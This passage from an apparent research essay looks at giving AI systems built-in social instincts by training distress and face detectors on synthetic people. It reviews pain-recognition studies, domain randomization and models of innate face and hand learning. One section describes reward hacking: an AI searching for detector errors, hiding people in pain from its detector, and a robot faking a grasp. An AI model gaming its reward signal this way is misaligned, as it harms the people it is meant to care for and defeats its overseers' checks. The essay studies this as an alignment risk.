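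These tests don't show how a speech detector trained only on synthetic voices would perform. Speech may be easier than crying, since listeners accept many cloned voices as human. But those clones imitate recordings of real people, so using them would indirectly bring real voices into the simulation.

### Pain

Pain is the hardest of these cues to study because researchers can't ethically cause severe pain to film it. The most widely used public collection shows 25 people with shoulder problems, who rarely show strong expressions of pain. Rendering could help, since an artist or a program can produce any number of agonized faces.

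The program first needs a definition of a pained face. Lin, Mehraban and colleagues (2025), in *Pain in 3D*, used a standard clinical index, which adds up the strength of several facial movements:

pain score = brow lowering + max(cheek raising, eyelid tightening) + max(nose wrinkling, upper-lip raising) + eye closure

Eye closure is scored 0 or 1 and each of the other movements 0 to 5, so the highest possible score is 16. The index correlates with the pain patients report, but it measures only facial muscle movements. Someone squinting into the sun, with a brow score of 2 and an eyelid score of 3, gets a 5, while someone lying still with a severe headache might get a 0.

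Lin and colleagues rendered 2,500 invented people with chosen pain scores, trained a model on them, and then trained it further on the real shoulder patients. Its estimates correlated with human coders' scores at 0.53, compared with 0.36 without the rendered faces. An older model that was already better improved only from 0.54 to 0.55, so the rendered faces seem to have helped the weaker model more than the stronger one. *Towards Synthetic Data Generation for Improved Pain Recognition in Videos* (2024) also reports better recognition of real pain after training with synthetic heads.

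Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAIN*, generated their faces by typing descriptions into a commercial image generator. They added 2,895 synthetic older people to about 226,000 real training images and tested the detector on 95 older adults, about half of whom had severe dementia. Average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks images of pain above the rest, rose from 0.345 to 0.369. Guessing would give about 0.125. Another common measure showed no clear improvement, and the score for people with dementia fell slightly. In both this experiment and Lin's, the model also trained on real patients, so we can't tell how well it would recognize real patients' pain after training on synthetic people alone.

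Generated distress may differ from real distress for several reasons. Actors try to make pain recognizable, while people in real pain often try to hide it. Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and many of those captioned "in pain" are probably posed. A face rendered from the clinical index moves only the muscles in the index. The faces that Wood and colleagues rendered didn't wrinkle properly when their expressions changed, and Lin and colleagues still consider skin texture and change over time to be weaknesses in their own work. Real patients also vary in ways that a designer might not anticipate. A stroke, for example, can leave half of a face unable to move.

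A check on the generated faces suggests that their scores aren't quite equivalent to those of real faces. Taati and colleagues measured the clinical index with FaceReader, a commercial program. The faces in pain averaged 6.7, higher than the others, but the neutral faces averaged 2.9, when a relaxed face should score close to 0. The generator may have given the neutral faces slightly tense expressions, or the program may have misread wrinkles in the older faces. Either way, a trigger with a threshold of 2 would fire on many of the neutral faces.

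More worryingly, FaceReader sometimes failed to find a face. It missed 1.2% of neutral faces, 1.9% of faces that were talking, laughing or smiling, and 12.4% of faces in pain. It also missed older people's faces much more often than young people's. Among faces in pain, it missed 29.9% of Black faces and 3.6% of White faces. The failure rate over all the images was 4.2%, which greatly understates the rate for Black faces in pain.

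In Byrnes's model, sympathy requires the conspecific flag to be on. An AI with a face detector like this one could feel sympathy for people in mild discomfort and lose it when their faces contorted, unless a voice or some other cue kept the flag on. The failures could be partly due to the image generator, because extreme expressions are harder to draw. But another program, Py-Feat, detected a face with near certainty in nearly every image, so neither pain nor synthetic images make such failures unavoidable.

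Engineers can choose how many people of each kind to render, which should make such gaps easier to close, but they don't always produce balanced sets. Lin and colleagues describe their 2,500 rendered faces as balanced by gender and ethnicity, but only 82 are Black and fewer than a third are women.

### Narrowing the gap

The easiest way to narrow the domain gap is to vary the rendering, which engineers call domain randomization. The designer lists everything that could differ between rendered and real people without making them less human, such as skin, lighting, background, camera angle and blur. For each image, the program picks a random value for each item. If skin is sometimes smooth and sometimes rough, smoothness no longer reliably indicates a person, so training pushes the detector toward features that stay the same, such as the layout of the face.

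Wood and colleagues measured how much this matters by removing parts of their procedure one at a time and testing the landmark network on real photographs. The table gives errors as percentages of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes.

| Training images | Error on ordinary photos | Error on difficult photos | Bad failures in a third set of 600 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 3.37 | 5.77 | 7 |
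| Rendered, full procedure | 3.09 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Rendered, no clothing | 3.20 | 5.09 | 6 |
| Rendered, no hair or clothing | 3.36 | 5.37 | 13 |
| Rendered, distortions of color and brightness only | 3.93 | 6.80 | 11 |
| Rendered, no random distortions | 4.25 | 7.87 | 24 |
| Rendered, no correction of labels | 5.61 | 8.43 | 28 |

Rotating, warping and blurring the finished images made more difference than hair and clothes did, though it takes very little work compared with modeling a head of 100,000 separate hairs. Without any distortion, the rendered faces were clearly worse training data than real photographs. However, randomization can cover only the differences that somebody has thought of, and the first BEDLAM collection, for example, did not include shoes.

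A designer who doesn't know how rendered images differ from real ones can use unlabeled photographs to find the differences. One method trains a second network to retouch the rendered images until a third can't distinguish them from photographs. The detector then learns from the retouched images with their original labels. Wood and colleagues warn that retouching can change what a picture shows. This would be a serious problem for a distress detector, because a retouching network trained mostly on cheerful photographs might turn a grimace into a smile to make it look more realistic, while the image kept the label "pain".

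Another method leaves the images alone and changes what the detector learns from them. The detector processes rendered and real images into the same set of internal features, and a separate classifier tries to guess from the features which kind of image it is looking at. Training adjusts the features to reduce

*L*(label) − *λL*(source)

where *L*(label) is the detector's error on the labeled rendered images, *L*(source) is the classifier's error in guessing the source, and *λ* sets how much the second term counts. Because of the minus sign, the features improve when the classifier gets worse at its job. Ideally, everything that distinguishes renderings from photographs disappears and everything that distinguishes people from objects remains.

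This can go wrong when the two sets of images have different contents. Suppose half of the rendered images show people but only a tenth of the photographs do. The classifier can then do better than chance by labeling an image "rendered" whenever it contains a person. To prevent this, training has to blur the distinction between people and objects, which the detector needs.

With a small labeled sample of real people, the designer can correct the threshold more directly, by running the finished detector on the sample and choosing the threshold that gives an acceptable number of misses. As in the earlier example with invented scores, this works only if the detector still scores real people higher than everything else.

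If a detector misses none of *n* randomly chosen people, we can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of people, a designer must test it on about 300 people without a single miss. Each group that the detector might treat differently needs its own sample of this size, so checking children, older people, several skin tones and people in pain would take thousands of pictures.

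The last row of the table shows that Wood and colleagues used a correction of this kind. Their rendered labels placed the jawline where it is on the 3D head, while human annotators mark the visible outline of the face. A small network learned from the real labels to convert the rendered style into the human one, without seeing any photographs. So the claim that they used "synthetic data alone" needs a qualification, although a trigger that only has to detect that someone is present wouldn't need this correction.

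A designer who keeps real people out of the simulation could still use all of these methods on the trigger, because the engineers can tune it on photographs before the AI's life begins. The AI receives only the trigger's output, which reveals very little about what the photographs looked like. But the learned assessors and the concepts they depend on can't adapt to unlabeled photographs unless the AI sees them, so varied rendering is the only one of these methods that can help them before release.

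Some designers may want a stricter separation, perhaps because they worry that a clever AI could inspect its own trigger and learn about the outside world. They would have to rely on varied rendering for the trigger as well. The trigger would still depend indirectly on real people, since the best rendered humans are made from scans of real heads and recordings of real movements.

The strict version seems unlikely to gain enough to justify the loss in accuracy. *Human-Centric Intelligence in the Era of Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that synthetic humans improve recognition when researchers combine them appropriately with real data, but warns that large-scale rendering also multiplies the renderer's artifacts and biases. It recommends evaluating the results on real people, including those underrepresented in the data. Byrnes's proposal to build the triggers with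 ordinary machine learning would allow this.

### When an AI looks for the detector's mistakes

All these tests use pictures collected without trying to fool the detector. An AI that gets rewards through the detector has a reason to find pictures that do fool it. Suppose the detector is wrong about only one in a million of the scenes the AI could bring about. A test with 10,000 random scenes has a 99% chance of finding no mistakes. An AI that tries ten million scenes will come across about ten mistakes, and it will learn to repeat the ones that increase its reward.

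Researchers have shown several times that such mistakes exist and that a search can find them. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used simulated evolution to breed pictures for an image classifier. The resulting pictures looked like static or abstract art to people, but the classifier identified them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. When the researchers retrained a handwritten-digit classifier to reject the pictures that had fooled it, simulated evolution found new ones. Retraining was more effective for a photograph classifier.

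Detectors can also be made to miss people. In 2019, researchers in Belgium printed a colorful patch that made a widely used detector overlook a person who held it in front of their body. This kind of mistake may be more tempting to an AI with sympathy, which could learn that its unpleasant feeling goes away when a certain blanket covers somebody in pain.

An AI doesn't need to understand the detector to fool it. In a 2017 experiment by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and its reward came from a model trained on human judgments of short videos. The robot learned by trial and error to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

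Crude detectors don't always lead to this in people. Human face detection fires on clouds and electrical sockets, yet few people spend much time looking at sockets. In Byrnes's account, a socket might briefly turn on the conspecific flag, but it doesn't seem to feel anything and can't approve of anyone, so looking at it brings little reward. But people do spend hours a day with characters on screens, which are much better at setting off the same circuits, and an AI could design characters to suit its own triggers.

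The obvious ways to make the detectors harder to fool also make them more likely to miss people. If any one of several detectors can turn on the flag, the AI has to fool only the weakest. If the face, voice and gait detectors must all agree, fooling them is much harder, but the AI will overlook a silent person in a hospital bed. Developers could also keep retraining the detectors on patterns that fool them, if they notice these patterns before the AI has come to like them.

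A simulated upbringing would be a poor test of these defenses. An AI in a world of blocks and swords can exploit only the patterns it can make from them. With a printer, a screen or an image generator, it can search a far larger set of patterns, so a trigger that held up for twenty simulated years might soon fail.

### What a benchmark can't measure

Researchers had begun testing pain detection with older volunteers before 2025, and Taati and colleagues report that a version of the technology is now under evaluation in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan. It is meant to watch residents who can't say that they are in pain and alert the staff. Even if it works perfectly and sends an alert whenever a resident's face shows pain, someone on the staff will still have to care enough to respond.

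In an AI with social instincts, the detector would send its signal to a circuit instead of a nurse. The detector would be equally accurate whether that circuit produced compassion or spite. An accurate label also does not guarantee that an assessor learns the right thing from it, or that the AI will want people to be well when they are out of sight. To find out, researchers have to connect a detector to a learner and observe what it learns to do.

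## Computer models in which a built-in detector teaches a learner

Byrnes and Cannell both rely on a learner becoming better than the crude detector that teaches it. A few research groups have built small systems that test this step. Most of these systems only learn to recognize things, such as hands, faces or words, and have no motive to respond to them.

### Learning about hands from moved objects

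Hands are difficult to learn about from video alone because they keep changing shape and are rarely the most eye-catching thing in view, yet babies soon pay attention to them. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, asked what a system would need at the start to do the same. They gave it a detector for "mover events", in which something moving touches a stationary thing and moves or changes it. Infants are sensitive to such events, though they may learn this sensitivity early in life.

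The detector contains no information about hands. It divides each video frame into cells of 30 by 30 pixels and fires when one cell goes through four steps:

1. The cell stays the same for at least two seconds.
2. Motion enters the cell and leaves again within a second.
3. The cell stays the same for another two seconds.
4. The cell now looks different from how it looked before the motion.

When somebody picks up a cup, the cell that held it goes through these steps. A person walking past a table doesn't set off the detector, because the table looks the same afterward. A rolling ball that knocks a toy away could produce a false alarm.

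Ullman and colleagues used about 65 minutes of black-and-white video, filmed with a stationary camera. Each time the detector fired, the program cut out the surrounding image patch and followed the moving thing for two seconds to collect more views of it. It gave a standard classifier 2,500 of these patches as examples of hands and 2,500 patches from nearby parts of the image as examples of other things.

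Only about 65% of the "hand" patches contained a hand, but the trained classifier's most confident detections were right 97% of the time. At that level of confidence, however, it found only 2% of all the hands, mostly ones grasping objects. These detections were more accurate than the training labels probably because the mistaken patches had little in common, which left hands as the main pattern to learn. Cannell's cat recognizer would benefit in the same way if its detector's errors were random.

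The next stage found many more hands without using the mover detector. The program trained one classifier on what hands look like and another on where they are relative to the face, shoulders and arms. If an arm was in a familiar position but the hand had an unfamiliar shape, the second classifier could find the hand and the first could learn the new shape. The first could then recognize that shape at the end of an arm in an unfamiliar position. The program retrained both classifiers on their most confident joint detections, first the top 2%, then the top 10% and 20%. After three rounds, the classifiers did almost as well as the same ones trained on hands that people had marked.

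This stage used videos of people gesturing with empty hands, which hardly ever set off the mover detector. The system therefore kept improving with almost no input from the detector that had first trained it. Unlike in the earlier invented example, a miss did not count as a label of 0, because the negative examples came only from the area around each detected hand.

Under Byrnes's narrower rule, an assessor learns only when the trigger fires, so it needs a source of negative labels. The surroundings of each detected person could provide them. In a crowd, though, the trigger might fire on one person and miss the neighbors, and the assessor would then learn that the neighbors were not people.

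### Why the choice of detector matters

Ullman and colleagues compared mover events with more general ways of choosing what to learn from. They used each method to select 2,500 regions from videos of people walking around and sometimes handling objects.

| Method of selection | Regions that contained a hand |
|---|---|
| Regions that stand out visually | 0.5% |
| Regions likely to contain an object of some kind | 0.2% |
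| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Any strong motion | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

This is some evidence against the view that an infant needs no built-in triggers, since general methods missed something that matters a great deal to people. But the comparison didn't include a learner driven by curiosity, which is what Cannell has in mind. *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* quotes a 2016 paper by Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, which cites the 2012 model as an example of internal signals that steer a learner toward particular features.

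The classifier trained on mover events was right 97% of the time on other people's gesturing hands. A classifier trained on video of a person's own hands, filmed by a camera worn near the head, was right only about 15% of the time, and it did even worse on hands that were handling objects. An AI might similarly learn little about human hands from watching its own robotic ones.

The same mover events also taught the system to judge where people were looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the program labeled the face in each event's frame with the direction from the face to the object. To judge a new face, the program found the ten most similar faces in its training data and averaged their directions, giving more weight to closer matches. It learned from videos of seven people and was nearly as accurate as human observers on an eighth. This is a better test of transfer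 than the hand test, which used only four actors and could include the same actor in both training and test videos.

Ullman and colleagues gave the gaze system a second detector, a finished one for faces, and discarded events in which it found no face. The system estimates gaze direction only within the flat image, so it can't represent someone looking straight into the camera. An AI that used it would need another way to detect eye contact, which Byrnes thinks is important for the wish to be liked.

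None of these tests changed what moves objects in the videos. Ullman and colleagues predict that if young monkeys often saw a mechanical device move things, the brain regions that represent hands might come to represent the device too. If the characters in Cannell's magical worlds moved objects by touching them with wands, the mover detector would teach an AI to look for wands. The detector doesn't need realistic skin or lighting, but it wouldn't fire if the characters moved objects from a distance, because nothing would enter the cell before the object left.

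### Training on three dots before birth

A built-in teacher could train the visual system before there is anything to see. During dreaming sleep, waves of activity travel from the brainstem to the visual areas, and fetuses seem to spend much of their time in a similar state. Bednar and Miikkulainen (2003), in *Learning Innate Face Preferences*, proposed that some of these waves have the shape of three dots in a triangle. The genome would then need to specify only the source of the patterns, and the visual system would learn from them the same way it later learns from real sights. This may be the idea Cannell recalled reading about.

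Their model has layers for the retina, the relay in the thalamus, the primary visual cortex and a higher area that can learn to detect faces. It uses Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. If *xᵢ* is the activity of input *i*, *y* is the activity of the receiving unit and *α* sets the speed of learning, each weight becomes

new *wᵢ* = (*wᵢ* + *αyxᵢ*) / Σⱼ(*wⱼ* + *αyxⱼ*)

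The division keeps the total weight constant, so one connection can grow only if others shrink. The unit becomes tuned to frequent patterns, and the built-in generator determines which patterns are frequent. Unlike the rule for a learned assessor, this rule has no ground-truth signal to predict.

Bednar and Miikkulainen first trained the model's visual cortex on 10,000 images of scattered discs, which produced edge detectors. They then trained the higher area on 10,000 images of three-dot triangles. The model had never received a picture of a face, but it matched newborns in every comparison of drawings where they had shown a significant preference. It also responded to 91% of 150 photographs of faces and only 4.3% of 348 images of natural scenes.

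If one view in ten contained a face, about 70% of this detector's positive labels would be correct, slightly more than for the mover events. But its errors are less random, because it also responds to dog and monkey faces and to other triangular arrangements of detailed patches. An assessor trained on its labels could learn to respond to dogs as well as people.

The face test was also fairly easy. The photographs showed 15 men without glasses, all at the same distance and in front of a blank background, and the model can detect faces of only one size. Bednar and Miikkulainen also had to give the photographs 2.5 times the brightness range of the drawings, so that facial features would have similar contrast in both. Otherwise, the model would have preferred drawn faces to real ones. They argue that a baby's visual system adapts to contrast by itself, which the model doesn't do. An AI's designers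 could easily add automatic contrast adjustment if they knew it was needed, but other differences between rendered and real faces might be harder to notice.

The built-in pattern doesn't have to be very precise. Bednar tried nine shapes, including bars and circles, and all of them produced some preference for photographed faces of the right size. Three dots worked best overall. By 2003, nobody had measured the shape of the waves in a sleeping brain, so the model showed that this kind of training could work, but whether it happens in real brains was still unknown.

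Unlike Byrnes's fixed triggers, the face detector in this model continues to learn after birth. Preliminary simulations suggested that early training on dots makes later learning about real faces faster and more reliable. They also suggested that this later learning weakens the response to simple drawings, which would explain why babies' preference for such drawings fades, without assuming that a second system takes over.

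If an AI built this way were raised in a simulation, its face detector would gradually specialize in rendered faces. Designers might limit this by continuing to mix the three-dot patterns into its training, much as the brain continues to produce waves during sleep. A little evidence from animals supports this, since interrupting the waves seems to increase the environment's influence on development.

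### Face detectors in untrained networks

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) suggest that even less may need to be built in. They gave the image network AlexNet random weights and didn't train it. In its last image-processing layer, about 250 of the 43,264 units responded more strongly to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs or scrambled faces. These units also responded to new photographs and to 50 computer-generated faces.

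Besides units for faces, Baek and colleagues found units that each preferred one of 39 categories, out of 1,000 in a large image collection. They suggest that such units are more likely to appear for things with a simple, distinctive layout. One of their analyses included 465 units for faces, 772 for horns and only 7 for hands. If the brain is similar, hands may need a teacher like the mover detector more than faces do.

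Such face-selective units wouldn't solve the symbol grounding problem, because their locations differ in every random network. Baek and colleagues found them by showing the network pictures that the researchers knew were faces. To test whether the network could detect faces, they trained a classifier on labeled examples to interpret the units' activity. A genome would contain neither the labels nor the units' locations. The finding is more useful for Cannell's proxy matching, which needs a crude face circuit early on.

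Training could also weaken the units' preference for faces. The preference became stronger when Baek and colleagues trained the network on images that included a category for faces. It became weaker when they removed nearly all faces from the training images, and also when they used the original image collection, which contains many faces but has no category for them. Seeing people may therefore not be enough to preserve a detector inside a learning network if nothing in the training rewards distinguishing people from other things.

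A newer result casts doubt on whether units in untrained networks are really category-selective. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, examined 20 untrained networks, including several copies of AlexNet. They required a much larger difference between a unit's response to its preferred category and its response to each of the others. None of the networks met this standard across faces, bodies and scenes. With a looser standard they found some selective units, but their preferences didn't reliably carry over to new pictures.

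The two groups used test pictures from the same public collection, so much of the disagreement probably comes from where they set the threshold. The stricter test is more relevant to a trigger, which has to work on people its designers have never seen. A random network may be a useful starting point for learning, but it seems too unreliable to supply an AI's labels.

Dipani and Ratan Murty also found strongly selective units in trained networks, but the units they found differed greatly depending on which test pictures they used. This is a problem for Byrnes's idea of letting an AI form its own concepts of emotions and then searching for them. Engineers who looked for "sadness" with one set of videos might label a different part of the network from engineers who used another set.

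### Finding a concept by what surrounds it

Hands and three-dot patterns have a visual form that a designer can describe in advance. In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) consider what a designer could do without knowing the visual form. Their example is a beaver that was raised in a house by people since infancy and built a "dam" out of household objects. The beaver can't have inherited a picture of those objects, so this is another case of the symbol grounding problem.

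Researchers have tested a much simpler version of the problem. A network receives a long series of images, each standing for one letter of English text, in a "font" that the designer has never seen. The pixels are in scrambled order, and nobody tells the network which letter an image represents, or even whether two images represent the same letter. The network must respond whenever the images spell "fnord", a word that people in a series of satirical novels fear by instinct.

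The built-in part is a table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English. For example, *h* follows *t* about 14% of the time. The learning part is an encoder, a small network that assigns each image a probability of being each letter. If *e*(*x*) is the probability that the current image is the letter *x*, and *B*(*y*|*x*) is the table's probability that *y* follows *x*, then the prediction for the next image is

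*d*(*y*) = Σₓ *B*(*y*|*x*) *e*(*x*)

Training adjusts the encoder so that its reading of the next image agrees with this prediction. An encoder could cheat by calling everything *e*, so the measure of error also requires each prediction to match its own image better than the other images. In symbols, the error is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log Σⱼ (*dᵢⱼeᵢⱼ* / Σₖ*eₖⱼ*)

where *N* is the number of images, *i* and *k* run over images, and *j* runs over letters. If all the images get the same letter, the sum in the denominator becomes large and so does the error.

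The table identifies a letter by the letters around it, whatever the letter looks like. Letter frequency alone would not be enough, because *h* and *l* are almost equally common in English, but *h* often follows *t* and *l* rarely does. A fixed detector then multiplies the encoder's probabilities for *f*, *n*, *o*, *r* and *d* and fires if the result is above a threshold.

With handwritten letters, the system was right 99.88% of the time on a test in which half the sequences were "fnord". In a harder version, photographs of objects stood for letters, so that any apple meant *a* and any bus meant *n*. The system was right 85% of the time on this version, though it identified fewer than a quarter of the individual photographs correctly. This suggests that several weak clues in a row can make a fairly good trigger.

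The trigger is less practical than the test suggests, because an important pattern may be rare in real life. At the same threshold, a million ordinary sequences would produce about 1,200 false alarms, even with handwritten letters.

The task also covers only 26 letters, and the handwriting encoder has about 50,000 adjustable parameters. Most training runs got stuck on a wrong assignment of images to letters, so Pickett and colleagues trained 64 encoders and kept the one with the lowest error. The system takes no actions and receives no rewards. A similar table for 30,000 words would have about 900 million entries, whereas Byrnes guesses that a full description of human drives would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. Pickett and colleagues suggest that a pretrained language model might replace the table.

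This approach is attractive for an AI leaving a simulation because it could still work if appearances changed completely, as long as events followed one another in the usual order. Children who fall often cry, and adults often come to comfort them, whether the children are rendered or real. But Pickett and colleagues trained a new encoder for each font, so the experiment doesn't show that learned concepts would survive the change. They also didn't test what happens when the order changes, since the table and the training text both came from English Wikipedia. A simulation whose inhabitants behaved oddly would be more like text in another language.

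A concept could also end up attached to the wrong thing. In the published version of *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (2025), Pickett and colleagues consider a robot that should pick up trash but learns to treat a dog as trash. They think a large enough set of relationships would prevent this, because the robot would have nothing suitable to match with "leash" or "tail". That seems plausible for dogs and trash, which have little in common, but less so for real people and film characters, since characters also fall, cry and receive comfort.

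### Agents that act

Some models include an agent that moves around and chooses what to approach. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) describes a virtual copy of Wood's chick chamber. A simulated chick moves around and turns its head while a camera in its head records small color images, 80,000 for each rearing condition. Researchers can train a network on these images, which are roughly what a chick would have seen.

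*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) compared living chicks with artificial deep reinforcement learning agents in matching chambers. Only some of the agents imprinted. Of the chicks, 87% developed the ability to recognize objects from new viewpoints, compared with 5% of the agents.

The low figure may reflect those agents more than artificial learners in general. But the variation between agents matters for Cannell's plan, which would carry over only the design from the sandbox. If the same design produces an attachment in some runs and not in others, a good result in the sandbox doesn't guarantee one in the final run. Developers would have to test the AI they intend to use, as Pickett and colleagues had to choose among their 64 encoders.

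*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) gives small agents built-in social drives. Each agent can encounter another agent, a stationary object or a "shadow", which in such experiments copies the other agent's movements but can't respond. Some agents received rewards for imitating and being imitated, others for influencing and being influenced. Both kinds came to interact mostly with each other, and took turns getting the reward for influence. Agents with only artificial curiosity showed no overall preference for each other.

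These drives depend on whether the other agent responds, so a change in graphics might hardly affect them. That is an advantage over a face detector, but it also means a responsive game character could satisfy them as well as a person could. The result counts against the idea that curiosity alone is enough to make agents social, though the evidence comes from a very simple world. It doesn't show that the agents care about others, because an agent can enjoy being imitated without registering whether its partner is suffering.

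None of these models combines a social trigger, a learned value and a move from simulated to real people. Bednar and Miikkulainen's model comes closest to making that move, since it learns from dots and responds to photographs, but it has no motives. The agents in *Wanting to be Understood* do have motives, but they never have to recognize a face or a cry.

Researchers could build a small model of the whole sequence with existing tools. A simulated agent would get a reward when a character's distress ended, while a fixed detector identified the distress and an assessor learned to predict the detector's signal. After training the agent with one style of graphics, they could switch to another and then to recorded video of actors, so that the detector failed on some of the new faces. Recorded video could test only whether the agent recognizes distress, because a recording can't respond to help.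 To test whether the agent still acts, a person would have to control a filmed or robotic figure. The most useful comparison would be between agents whose assessors treat the absence of a detector signal as a correction and agents whose assessors ignore it. The experiment would need to run long enough after the switch for any fading of the learned response to show.
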